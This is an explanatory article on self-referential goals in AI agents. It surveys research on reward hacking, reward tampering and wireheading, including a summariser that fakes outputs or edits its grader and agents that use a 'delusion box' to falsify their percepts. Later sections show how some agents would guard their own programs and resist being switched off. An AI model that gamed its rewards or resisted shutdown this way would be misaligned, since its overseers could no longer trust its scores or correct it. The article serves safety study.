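# Self-referential utility functions: goals specified by a system's own outputs and internal states

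## What it means for a goal to refer to the agent that has it

A utility function is a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome, and an agent with one picks the action whose results it expects to score highest. Most goals people would think to give a machine concern the world outside it, such as a clean floor or a won game of chess. A self-referential utility function scores something the agent itself produces or contains. The score may depend on the agent's actions, its sensor readings, its own program, its confidence, or the mark it gives its own work. An agent usually has much more control over these things than over the world, so one that searches hard for a high score tends to find ways to raise it through them. Researchers first worked out the consequences in mathematical models of idealised agents. They now study them in language models too, since developers increasingly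 use a model's evaluations of its own output in training.

### The loop between agent and environment

Nearly all the formal work starts from one model, which *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan et al., 2016) sets out compactly. At each time step t, the agent emits an action aₜ, such as a motor command, a chess move or a paragraph of text. The environment then returns a percept eₜ, which is everything the agent receives at that step. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far, a₁e₁a₂e₂…. The agent's policy is the rule that maps each history to the next action. To choose well, the agent also needs beliefs, which assign a probability to each percept that might follow a given history and action.

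The goal enters as a function u that gives every history a number between 0 and 1. Because the interaction may never end, the agent adds these numbers up with a discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1:

U = u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + … = Σ γᵗ⁻¹uₜ

Here uₜ is the utility at step t. Each step of delay multiplies a utility's weight by γ, so with γ = 0.9 a utility ten steps later counts for about a third as much. The total can never exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in this case, so the agent can compare futures of unlimited length. It chooses the policy with the highest expected total.

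Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical scores, is a special case of this scheme. The percept has two parts, an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ, and the utility of a history is the last reward received. Reward and utility still differ, because an agent uses its utility function to choose, while its reward comes from another process, which can compute the number wrongly and which the agent may be able to influence. A reward may also just adjust a system during training, without ever becoming the system's goal, and researchers dispute how often trained models come to pursue it.

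Suppose one chess program assigns utility 1 to positions in which it has checkmated its opponent, and another assigns utility 1 to histories in which its reward channel reads 1. The two programs make the same moves in ordinary play, but they behave differently once something other than checkmate can make the channel read 1.

### One task, two scores

The designer of an agent's reward process has an intended reward in mind, the score they would give if they knew the true situation. The agent receives its reward from an implemented reward function, which may be a program, another model or a person. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that this function is typically a program on a nearby computer. It works from whatever data the sensors collect. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading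 in Language Models?*, write the intended reward as R*(s), a function of the true state s, and the implemented reward as R̃(o), a function of an observation o. The two rewards can differ because the observation may leave out much of the state and because the agent's actions may shape the observation directly.

Their opening case is an agent that learns to write summaries. It can raise its score by writing better ones or by taking control of the measurement. To illustrate the conflict with invented numbers, suppose that at each step the agent can "work", which yields an honest summary, or "fake", which yields a worthless one that gets full marks.

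| | True quality (intended reward) | Measured score (implemented reward) |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fake | 0 | 1 |

Working earns 0.6 more than faking under the intended reward but 0.4 less under the implemented reward. Over an endless run with γ = 0.9, an agent that always works collects 6 under both rewards, while one that always fakes collects 10 under the implemented reward and 0 under the intended one. The two rewards match exactly for honest work, so a designer who tested the implemented reward only on honest summaries would find no fault in it.

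Africa and Ting prove the general version. Suppose that faking is always available and always earns the maximum reward of 1, and that no honest action can earn more than some r below 1. Then faking now beats working now by at least 1 − r, whatever the discount factor. In the example, that margin is 0.4. A better summariser, with r = 0.95, would still gain 0.05 by faking. The proof depends on the assumption that faking never fails. If faking failed half the time and earned 0 when it failed, it would average 0.5, less than the 0.6 from honest work, so the proof does not rule out deterrence or detection.

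None of this requires the agent to be confused. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) discuss an agent that finds a software flaw in its reward function. They observe that from the agent's point of view the flaw is "simply how the environment works", so exploiting it is a strategy like any other.

### Seven things a goal can refer to

A real agent runs on hardware inside the world it acts on, whereas the textbook loop separates the agent from its environment. The real agent's reward, as Amodei and colleagues note, has to be computed somewhere, "such as a sensor or a set of transistors". *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) finds that such an agent's actions could corrupt its reward signal, reward function, observations and beliefs. A goal can refer to any of these, and to the agent's outputs.

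- Actions. The utility depends on which action the agent takes, whatever comes of it. An agent whose utility function gives full marks for answering "yes" succeeds completely by answering "yes".
- Received signals. The utility depends on what reaches the agent's sensors. A cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and the "delusion box" of the theoretical literature, an imagined device that lets an agent write its own percepts, takes the same idea to its limit.
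- The goal code. The utility function sits in a program that the agent can edit. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a chess agent finds that the text interface for entering moves also accepts a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.
- Beliefs and confidence. The utility depends on what the agent takes to be true, or on how sure it is. A cleaning agent that earns reward for believing the room is tidy could overwrite the stored belief and leave the room alone.
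- Self-grades. The agent scores its own output, and the score counts. A language model might write a summary, follow it with a number from 0 to 1, and receive that number as its reward.
- Predictions. The agent earns a score for forecasts that change what they forecast. If an advertising program prints the ads it expects to be popular in larger type, more people see those ads and the forecast helps to make itself true.
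- Outputs that someone else judges. The utility depends on another party's opinion of the agent's work. If the test of a clean office is whether the user seems happy on seeing it, sweeping the dirt under the rug can pass.

The agent controls some items on this list much more than others. It has complete control over the grade it gives itself but only partial control over a user's opinion, which may also improve because the agent has done good work.

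Self-reference can also be useful in a goal. In their paper on self-modification, Everitt and colleagues say the main advantage of utility functions over plain reward is that they can take the agent's own actions into account, which lets a designer withhold utility from histories in which the agent interfered with its reward signal. They also mention "knowledge-seeking" agents, which gain utility from percepts they had thought improbable. This goal refers to the agent's own beliefs, but the agent can satisfy it only by observing things it cannot yet predict.

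### Reward hacking and reward tampering

Reward hacking, the broadest term for these failures, means getting a high score in any way the designer did not intend. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, in terms of a true reward and an imperfect proxy for it. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. The summariser's measured score is hackable by this definition. If the agent fakes a fraction p of the time, its measured score is 0.6 + 0.4p and its true quality is 0.6 − 0.6p, so faking more often raises the score and lowers the quality.

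Skalse and colleagues show that if one counts all policies, including those that choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only when it or the true reward is constant. This is largely because the standard is so strict: a proxy fails if even one change of policy raises the proxy but lowers the true reward. Among deterministic policies, or any finite set of random ones, useful unhackable pairs of proxy and true reward always exist. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical definition, in which reward hacking has occurred if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it would be under a base policy, such as typical human behaviour. By that definition, a summariser that started at a true quality of 0.5 and ended up faking has hacked its reward, but one that was worthless to begin with has not, because its true quality did not fall.

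Reward tampering is narrower. In their paper on the subject, Everitt and colleagues limit it to inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward, which excludes cases where the agent merely exploits a badly chosen measure. They describe two kinds. Function tampering changes the implemented reward function or the feedback that trains it. For example, an agent that receives software updates from its manufacturer might design its own update, with a reward function that always returns the maximum. Input tampering falsifies the information the reward function receives. In their example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

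The summariser could get its score of 1 in any of three ways. It could fill its text with phrases that the grading program overrates, which is reward hacking without tampering. It could give the grader a different source document that matches its worthless summary, or it could edit the grading program to return 1. The scores are the same in all three cases, so nobody can tell from them alone which one occurred.

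Whether an action counts as tampering also depends on the designer's assumptions. A bug in some versions of Super Mario lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent might use it to set the score directly. The game allows all of these moves, so they count as tampering only because the designer assumed that playing the game would not change the scoring program. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. Their definition requires specifying which part of the environment is the reward function and the conditions under which the designer expects it to work.

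The distinction affects the remedy. A designer can fix the problem of overrated phrases with a better measure, but a better measure doesn't help if the agent can replace it. In that case, as Africa and Ting argue, the designer needs a system in which the agent cannot gain control of its reward signal.

### Wireheading

"Wireheading", the older word for reward tampering, comes from an experiment on rats, by way of science fiction. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, reported that an electric current in certain parts of a rat's brain works as a reward. They discovered this by accident when an electrode missed its target and the rat kept returning to the corner where it had received the shock, according to an account by Olds reprinted in Thompson (1999), *James Olds*. The experimenters later kept the rat from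 food for 24 hours and put it in a T-shaped maze with mash at both ends and the current available halfway along one arm. The rat learned to run to that point, and it stopped there every time without continuing to the food.

Other rats could press a pedal to stimulate their own brains. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, recorded rates as high as 7,000 presses an hour. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and began again. Writers on AI tend to tell a starker story, in which the rats forget to eat and sleep. Olds's results varied with the site of the electrode, and animals with electrodes in the telencephalon, towards the front of the brain, seemed to reach satiation. The analogy is also loose because the rats learned to use a shortcut that the experimenters had built, rather than wiring themselves up.

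The word "wirehead" comes from Larry Niven's novella *Death by Ecstasy* (1969) and related stories, where it means a person with an implant that stimulates the brain's pleasure centre. Wireheads in these stories usually die because they neglect everything else.

AI researchers have never agreed on one meaning of "wireheading". The forum post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* reserves the word for direct interference with the reward signal on its way into the learning algorithm, and treats function tampering and input tampering as separate. One commenter replied that all three belong together because judging plans by the agent's current values solves them all, but another doubted that it does. Africa and Ting apply the word to any manipulation of the measurement, including inflated self-grades. Majha and colleagues extend it to agents that corrupt their own beliefs, and conjecture that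 every other mismatch between an agent's goals and its designer's is a flaw in the specification. Some researchers also use it for an agent that replaces its goal with one that is easy to meet. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) uses it for agents that relieved an internal signal of need but left their task undone, although solving it would have earned them more.

*Defining AI wireheading* acknowledges that no definition of the word can be perfectly precise. This imprecision causes trouble mainly when someone claims a design "avoids wireheading", because a safeguard that stops an agent from editing its reward program may not stop it from taping a picture over its camera.

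## Utility functions defined on the agent's own actions

A utility function can depend only on the agent's own actions, such as one that gives the maximum score for answering "yes". For any behaviour, however complicated, there is a utility function of this kind under which that behaviour is optimal.

### A utility function for every policy

Everitt and colleagues give the construction in a few lines of their paper on self-modification. Take any policy π, and let the utility function u^π pay 1 whenever the agent's latest action is the one π prescribes after the history so far:

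u^π(a₁e₁…aₜeₜ) = 1 if aₜ = π(a₁e₁…aₜ₋₁eₜ₋₁), and 0 otherwise

An agent that follows π earns the maximum of 1 at every step, whatever percepts it receives, so its total is the highest possible, 10 when γ = 0.9. Departing from π at step t reduces the total by γᵗ⁻¹, so a single departure at step 3 reduces it to 9.19. π is therefore the only optimal policy, and the agent can work this out without knowing anything about its environment.

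For the agent that writes summaries, one such function assigns a utility of 1 to faking, so always faking is optimal. Another assigns 1 to working on odd-numbered steps and faking on even-numbered ones. Neither function depends on the summaries' true quality or their measured score.

The construction assumes that the run never ends. Suppose π tells the agent to switch itself off at step 1 and to press a button at any later steps. If the agent gets no utility while switched off, obeying gives a total of 1. Disobeying once and then pressing the button forever gives 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, so π is no longer optimal. The designer can fix this by making the function assign 0 to every step after the first departure from π.

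### A description that fits anything

Every policy maximises some utility function defined on the agent's own actions, so knowing that a system maximises such a function doesn't rule out any behaviour. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this fact in a well-known argument against an inference people had drawn from "coherence arguments". These arguments conclude that an agent does best by its own standards if it assigns consistent values to things and maximises the expected total. For example, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up holding what it had at the start. Some people inferred that a highly capable AI would be goal-directed, meaning that it would consistently steer the world towards certain outcomes, and so would be dangerous if people wanted different ones.

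Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, reconstructs Shah's objection before disputing it. A creature that twitches on the ground maximises the utility function that assigns 1 to exactly the twitches it makes in each situation. Maximising expected utility is therefore compatible with behaviour that nobody would call goal-directed. Circular trades also stop being evidence of irrationality once an agent can care about whole histories. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home ends up where they began, but this isn't irrational, because they wanted the visit.

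*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic and proposes a test for when a utility function is informative to an observer. Under this test, a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as a maximiser. The twitching robot fails because a program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts it perfectly, while a program that simulated the world and looked up the utility of each possible twitch would be longer and no more accurate. The function that rewards whatever the robot does also can't be used to predict the robot's behaviour, since nobody can write it down without already knowing what the robot will do. A chess program is easier to predict as a maximiser, because working out which move would win takes much less work than going through the code by hand.

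Commenters on that post raised two difficulties. The first was that the best model many people have of their laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, yet they need not fear that it will take over the world. The reply was that a mouse is goal-directed too, and that danger grows with how well a system optimises. The second difficulty is more serious: to apply the test to a new design, someone would have to work out how the system behaves, and by then they could check directly whether it deceives people.

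Grace replies instead that coherence arguments apply to an agent's internal workings as well as its visible behaviour. An assistant program might agree to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrade to one with morning classes for $7, and then accept a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. It would then be paying $6 for no more than the $5 membership offered. An observer could interpret the program as wanting that exact sequence of purchases. But if it wants a good membership and wants to save money, and weighs the two differently in each comparison, then the program or its makers have a reason to change it. The changed version will probably weigh memberships against money more consistently, and is unlikely to start wanting the odd sequence for its own sake. Coherence could therefore make goal-directed behaviour more likely without making any behaviour impossible.

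Grace does not know how strong this pressure is, and notes that humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. Grace also concedes that the pressure may not apply to a system with nothing like preferences. Shah's central point therefore still holds. The existence of a utility function that fits an AI's behaviour is no evidence for or against the AI steering towards outcomes, so anyone who expects it to do so needs evidence from how it was built, trained or selected.

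### Goals that depend on their own answer

The function u^π mentions actions, but it is not circular, because the designer settles π before the agent chooses anything. A goal becomes circular when the right action depends on what the agent in fact does. Suppose an agent must output 0 or 1, and someone has already made an accurate prediction of its output. One utility function pays 1 if the output matches the prediction, and another pays 1 if it differs. (The prediction has to be something separate from the output. A function that compared the output with itself would pay the same whatever the agent did.)

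Under the matching goal, an agent does best to output whatever it is predicted to output. Both 0 and 1 are therefore consistent outputs, and the goal gives no reason to choose between them. Under the differing goal, an agent predicted to output 0 does best to output 1, and an agent predicted to output 1 does best to output 0. The prediction is wrong in both cases, so no definite output is both the agent's best choice and correctly predicted.

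Letting the agent randomize removes the contradiction. Let p be the probability that the agent outputs 1, and let the prediction be an independent draw with the same probability, as if made by a copy of the agent.

| Goal | Expected utility of output 1 | Expected utility of output 0 | Consistent values of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the prediction | p | 1 − p | 0, 1/2 and 1 |
| Differ from the prediction | 1 − p | p | 1/2 |

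With p = 1/2, both outputs are worth 0.5 under the differing goal, so the agent can toss a fair coin without losing utility, and the prediction correctly gives the probability of each output. The matching goal also has a solution at 1/2, but it gives a utility of only 0.5, while the solutions at 0 and 1 give 1. An agent can therefore be consistent and still get only half the utility available to it.

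These solutions are fixed points, values of p that the agent's best response reproduces. Under the differing goal, the best response is p = 1 when the predicted p is below 1/2 and p = 0 when it is above. At exactly 1/2 every mixture of outputs is equally good, so the graph of best responses against predictions includes the whole vertical segment from 0 to 1, which crosses the diagonal where response and prediction are equal. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem generalises this result to any closed, bounded set of possible predictions that contains the line segment between any two of its points. It guarantees a fixed point if each prediction has at least one best response, any mixture of best responses is also a best response, and the graph contains all its boundary points.

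### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the same idea to describe programs that reason about themselves and one another. The paper begins with matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. If the players are deterministic programs that can each predict the other, no pair of choices is stable. If they try to predict by running each other's code, both run forever. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program will stop, does not help because it cannot in general predict programs that consult it.

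A reflective oracle is another imaginary device. It takes a machine M, which may itself consult the oracle, and a number p. The oracle must answer 1 if M's probability of returning 1 is above p, and 0 if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random with any odds.

The oracle avoids the liar paradox because it may answer randomly, but only when the probability in question is exactly 1/2. Consider a machine that asks the oracle whether the machine itself will return 1 with probability above 1/2, then returns the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered 1, the machine would always return 0 and the answer would be wrong. Always answering 0 fails in the same way. If the oracle answers 1 half the time, the machine returns 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the random answer is allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues prove, with an infinite-dimensional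 version of Kakutani's theorem, that some oracle can meet its conditions for every machine of this kind at once.

An agent can use such an oracle to choose between two actions. It constructs a machine E that returns 1 with probability ½(u₁ − u₀ + 1), where u₁ and u₀ are the expected utilities of actions 1 and 0. This probability is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The agent queries the oracle on whether the probability is above 1/2 and outputs the answer, 1 or 0, as its action. For the summariser, let action 0 be working and action 1 be faking. Under the measured score, the probability is ½(1 − 0.6 + 1) = 0.7, so the agent fakes. Under the intended reward, it is ½(0 − 0.6 + 1) = 0.2, so the agent works.

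The circular goals fit the same scheme. Under the differing goal, E returns 1 with probability ½((1 − p) − p + 1) = 1 − p, where p is the chance that the oracle answers 1. This is the liar machine again, and the only consistent behaviour is a coin toss. Under the matching goal, E returns 1 with probability p. The agent in effect asks the oracle whether it is likely to output 1, then outputs the answer. Some reflective oracles make it output 0, some 1, and some make it toss a coin, so its behaviour depends on the oracle as well as its utility function.

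The same holds for several agents together. Fallenstein and colleagues show that agents built this way always play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own. They also show that for every equilibrium of a game, there is a reflective oracle that produces it. They relate the result to "self-ratification", an older idea in decision theory that an action is acceptable only if it still looks best once the agent accounts for what choosing it reveals. For example, tossing a coin passes this test in matching pennies against an accurate predictor, but playing heads does not.

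Nobody can build a complete reflective oracle, but approximations exist. Solving a finite game gives suitable answers to a finite set of questions about machines that consult the oracle a limited number of times. For the liar machine, this game has three players. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the theory to players who know neither the game nor their opponents' strategies. It finds strategies that come close to a Nash equilibrium and are "limit-computable", which means a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, although it may be impossible to tell when it has settled.

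### How a program can refer to itself

All of this supposes that a program can mention itself in the first place. That seems impossible at first, since a program that contained a full quotation of its own text would have to be longer than itself. The way round is to include instructions for rebuilding the text. Someone who carries out the following instruction will write out exactly the same line:

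Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Kleene's second recursion theorem generalizes this trick. Let f be any procedure that takes the text of a program and an input y. Then some program e, given y, computes f(e, y), so e can use its own source code in any way that f can. To construct e, let D(x) be the text of the program that, given y, runs x on the pair (x, y). Let d be a program that takes x and y and computes f(D(x), y). Set e = D(d). Running e on y means running d on the pair (d, y), which computes f(D(d), y) = f(e, y). Fallenstein and colleagues use the theorem to let each agent's program refer to the others' code and, through that code, to its own.

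A program can easily refer to its own source code, but having that code does not let it predict its own output. If it tries to do so by running a copy of itself, the copy runs another copy and the process never finishes, so self-prediction requires something like the oracle.

Everitt and colleagues study agents whose actions can include choosing a new policy by name, and they show that some policies cannot have names. Suppose an agent has two ordinary actions, left and right, and each of its choices also names the policy it will follow next. Another policy could then be defined to do the opposite of what any named policy q would do when the history so far consists of one choice naming q. This policy differs from every named policy in at least one situation, so it cannot be one of them. Everitt and colleagues argue this by counting. If every policy could be named in an action, there would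 have to be at least as many policies as sets of policies, which is impossible because a set always has more subsets than members.

Every policy has a matching utility function in the mathematical sense, but an engineer could write down only a small fraction of these functions as computer programs. Programs are finite strings, so one can list them all in order. No list can contain every rule that maps infinitely many possible histories to actions, so most policies have no program, and neither do the utility functions that match them.

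### One press or every press

The goals "press this button" and "keep pressing this button" can lead to very different behaviour once the agent can affect how long it goes on acting. Suppose that at each step it has a 5% chance of breaking down for good, after which it earns nothing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an agent that earns 1 per press and always presses expects a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or about 6.9. If it instead spends the first step reinforcing itself, it earns nothing on that step but, if it survives, can then press for ever without risk. Its expected total is then 0.9 × 0.95 × 10 = 8.55.

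| What the utility function pays for | Value of pressing from the start | Value of reinforcing first |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing now, with later steps ignored | 1 | 0 |
| Every press, now or later | 6.9 | 8.55 |
| Every press up to the first step without one, then nothing | 6.9 | 0 |

Only the agent that counts every press has a reason to stop pressing and protect itself. For the same reason, it would guard the button and resist anyone who wanted to switch it off. With a discount factor below about 0.84, however, even this agent would rather press than reinforce. The last row shows the effect of the repair described earlier for a policy that might end the run. With that repair, protection is worthless to the agent unless it can arrange it without missing a press.

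The goal "print the largest number you can" splits into the same two cases. If utility depends on a single output of 100 digits, the agent prints 100 nines and cannot do better. If it depends on whatever number has appeared by the end of a long run, every further digit makes the number ten times larger. Utility must stay below 1, so suppose d digits are worth d/(d + 1). After a million digits, another one adds only about a trillionth, but an agent with no other goal still has a reason to secure the time, memory and electricity to print it.

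Shah's twitching robot belongs with the present-act goals. According to *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Shah agrees that a robot that tried to twitch for as long as possible would be dangerous, but the example concerns one that just twitches. The post adds that if an agent were given a detailed description of the world, specifying the exact consequences of the robot's twitching, as its target, it would have reasons to seek computing power, an accurate model of its surroundings and protection from being switched off, because it would have to work out how to hit the target. The robot has no such reasons because it never has to search for its twitches.

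An action-based goal does not by itself give an agent reason to gain resources. An agent in a deterministic environment might have two possible first actions, each followed by equally many sequences of later actions. For any utility function over complete sequences that favours one first action, swapping the utilities of the two branches produces a counterpart that favours the other. Neither first action therefore has an advantage across all such functions, even if one would put the agent in charge of a power station. Gaining resources does have an advantage when a goal adds up outputs over time and the agent's circumstances limit how many it can produce.

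### Never lying, or lying as little as possible

Moral philosophers have long argued over rules with the same structure. Scheffler (1985) defined an "agent-centred restriction" as, roughly, a rule that it is sometimes wrong to break even when breaking it would minimise total violations of that rule and have no other morally relevant effect. If killing is restricted in this way, a person may not kill one innocent to stop other people from killing five. Hammerton (2017), in *Agent-Relativity and the Foundations of Moral Theory*, contrasts "Each agent must not kill innocent people" with "Each agent must minimize the killing of innocent people". The first is agent-relative because it gives each person a different aim that concerns their own conduct, while the second gives everyone the same aim. Hammerton draws a parallel distinction, which has received much less attention, between rules that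 are relative to a moment and rules that are not.

That distinction determines what an agent should do when one lie today would spare it from telling five tomorrow. An agent that minimises its own lies should lie today. If each lie carries a penalty of 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the penalty is 1 for lying today and 4.5 for waiting. An agent that must not lie now, whatever happens later, should refuse, even though it will end up telling more lies.

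A single fixed utility function can reproduce the refusal to lie if it assigns 1 to each step before the agent's first lie and 0 to every step from then on. The agent then gets nothing more if it lies today, but gets 1 for today if it waits. This function rewards the length of an honest record, so it differs from a plain prohibition in two ways. The agent may take extreme measures to avoid situations that could force it to lie, and after one lie it is indifferent to telling more. One could instead give the agent a new utility function at every step, with overriding weight on not lying at that step only. This captures the prohibition better, but the agent's goals keep changing.

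Philosophers disagree about which verdict is right for people. Johnson (2019), in *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology*, considers someone who can avoid killing five people only by killing one now. Johnson rejects the view that people may violate a constraint to reduce their own violations, and proposes constraints that are relative to times as well as agents. Côté (2021), in *A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One's Own Rights Violations*, defends minimising one's own violations, arguing that a person's choices should be consistent over time.

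Portmore's *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions* describes two ways to build a restriction into a moral theory. One is a side-constraint, which forbids certain acts whatever they would achieve, even when committing one would let the agent commit fewer overall. The other gives the agent the end of not performing such acts and weighs that end against others. Portmore favours the second approach and counts acts themselves among the ends a person can achieve, as someone achieves the end of running by running. A utility function defined on actions also treats acts as ends, and uses numbers to weigh them.

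Uncertainty is a problem for the absolute version. An agent can rarely be sure that a statement will mislead nobody, so if it had to avoid even the slightest risk, it could say almost nothing. A side-constraint can avoid this by defining the forbidden act more narrowly. In Portmore's example, the rule forbids taking a chance n of killing an innocent person unless the act saves at least n × 1,000 lives, so a 50% risk would be permissible only if the act saves at least 500. The designer of an honest machine would have to choose a similar threshold, and the machine would apply it using its own estimate of the risk.

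## Goals defined on the signals the agent receives

An agent whose goal concerns only its own actions can achieve it without observing anything. If the goal instead concerns its percepts, the agent must receive the right ones, but it may be able to produce them itself. For example, a cleaning robot whose goal is to see no mess can close its eyes.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) ask what highly capable agents would do with this kind of control. They divide the environment into an inner environment, where the agent's task lies, and a "delusion box" between it and the agent. At each step the agent outputs an action, which affects the inner environment, and a program d, which the box runs on the percept the inner environment returns. The agent receives the result. At the start d leaves every percept unchanged, but the agent can replace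 it with any function. The box represents any means an agent might have of altering its own input, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers reward.

The agents are variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives more weight to those produced by shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No physical computer could run it, but such an agent never misses a better plan for lack of computing power, so what it does with the box depends only on its goal and its beliefs. Ring and Orseau mostly support their results with informal arguments rather than full proofs.

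Their reward-seeking agent has the simplest goal: its utility at each step is the reward in its latest percept. The agent programs the box to report a reward of 1 from then on. The totals below are for the agent that writes summaries, over ten steps without discounting.

| Ten steps of | Total on the signal | Total on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Working, with the box unused | 6 | 6 |
| Faking | 10 | 0 |
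| Working while the box reports 1 | 10 | 6 |

The last row is possible because the agent programs the box separately from choosing its ordinary action. That case scores no higher on the signal than faking does, so a utility function defined on the signal gives the agent no reason to do the work.

The agent may not know at first that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let r be the average reward it expects if there is a box and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), since the agent can get no more than 1 per step if there is no box. The agent therefore starts using the box by the time P exceeds 1/(2 − r). For the summariser, r is 0.6, so this threshold is 1/1.4, or about 71%. If honest work earns 0.6 whether or not the box exists, and trying to use a box that doesn't exist earns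 nothing, the threshold is 60%.

### Agents that seek goals, predictions and knowledge

The goal-seeking agent earns a utility of 1 once, when its percepts first pass some test, and each step of delay halves that value. Suppose the honest route takes five steps, while the shortest series of percepts that passes the test takes two. The honest route is worth 1/32 and the box at least P/4, so the agent will use the box once P exceeds 1/8. A long and difficult goal makes the box more attractive because using it avoids more delay.

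The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts its next percept. A box that repeats the same percept is easier to predict than the real world, so once the agent thinks that a box probably exists, it programs the box to produce a predictable sequence.

The knowledge-seeking agent behaves differently. Its utility is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the probability it originally assigned to the history h, so it does best when its percepts rule out as many of its hypotheses as possible. It learns nothing about the inner environment from percepts it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that it might use the box at times but would not rely on it.

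Of the three agents that rely on the box, the reward-seeking agent needs to falsify only the reward and can still see everything else. The other two have to overwrite their observations, so they can no longer see the world.

Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) objects that such an agent's goal is too specialised, since people want agents for many kinds of task. A knowledge-seeking summariser would write a good summary only if doing so taught it something. It would also place no value on anything it damaged during an experiment.

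### Protecting the source of the signal

An agent that blinds itself may fail to notice a threat. Ring and Orseau study this risk by placing the agent's own program in the inner environment, where other processes can read and overwrite it. For comparison, they define a survival agent, which earns 1 at each step if its program is unchanged and 0 otherwise.

In the case analysed, the only possible replacement for the agent's program is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box output 0. The reward-seeking agent can then collect a reward of 1 while its program is intact, and gets less once the simpleton replaces it. Its utility therefore matches the survival agent's, and the two behave identically if both know how the environment works. A summariser in this position would set the box to output 1 and use its ordinary actions to protect its program.

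This equivalence depends on what the replacement does. If the simpleton left the box reporting 1, the reward would continue and the agent would have nothing to protect. Ring and Orseau nevertheless argue more generally that, "under reasonable circumstances", reward-seeking agents with access to a delusion box can behave exactly like survival agents.

They expect the goal-seeking agent either to pursue its goal honestly or to make itself safe first, perhaps by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats, and then use the box. The prediction-seeking agent has to watch the world to stay safe, but watching leads to prediction errors. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its program because it needs the program to investigate anything, but survival alone gives it no utility.

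The survival agent has its own weakness. Once it believes an action is sufficiently likely to delete its program for one step, it never tries that action again, so it never finds out whether the danger has passed.

### Scoring the whole history

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) proposes agents that maximise a utility function of their entire history instead of a reward. That history includes the agent's actions, so it records any instruction the agent gave the box, and the utility function can give no weight to readings that the agent knows it falsified. The summariser's function might count a score only if the summariser did not interfere with the measurement. Ten steps of faking would then be worth 0, and ten steps of work would still be worth 6.

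Bayes' theorem leads to the same conclusion about a falsified score. Suppose the summariser thinks there is a 50% chance that its summary is good, and that an honest grader gives full marks to 90% of good summaries and 20% of bad ones. Full marks from that grader should raise the probability to 82%. But if the summariser programmed the box to report full marks, it would have seen them whether the summary was good or bad, so the probability should stay at 50%.

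In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch describes AIXI's reward as a set of bars on a screen, which AIXI tries to raise by any available means. With a utility function on histories, the screen instead gives the agent information about whatever the designer values. Heinisch considers this safer but harder, because the designer must describe in advance which patterns in the world are valuable. One commenter objected that the agent must still tell real utility from apparent utility using only its sensory data. A record of its actions helps only if the agent can recognise which of them falsified the data. If the summariser found by chance a phrase that crashed the grading program and left a score of 1 on the screen, a utility function that discounted only known forms of tampering would count that score.

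Dewey also describes a value learner, an agent that is unsure which utility function is correct and learns about it from experience. It chooses the action a with the highest value of

V(a) = Σ P(h | a) Σ P(U | h) U(h)

where the first sum runs over possible complete histories h and the second over candidate utility functions U. The agent scores each future by the utility functions it would find credible if that future came about. *Value learners & wireheading* motivates this with a drone that has to take a sandwich to a customer's home or workplace. Suppose the drone considers the two equally likely and can check for a small cost. By its present mixture of goals, either destination is worth 0.5 and checking adds nothing. By the goal it will have after checking, the right delivery is worth 1, so checking is worthwhile at any cost below 0.5. The same rule can lead an agent to arrange its evidence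 so that it learns an easier goal.

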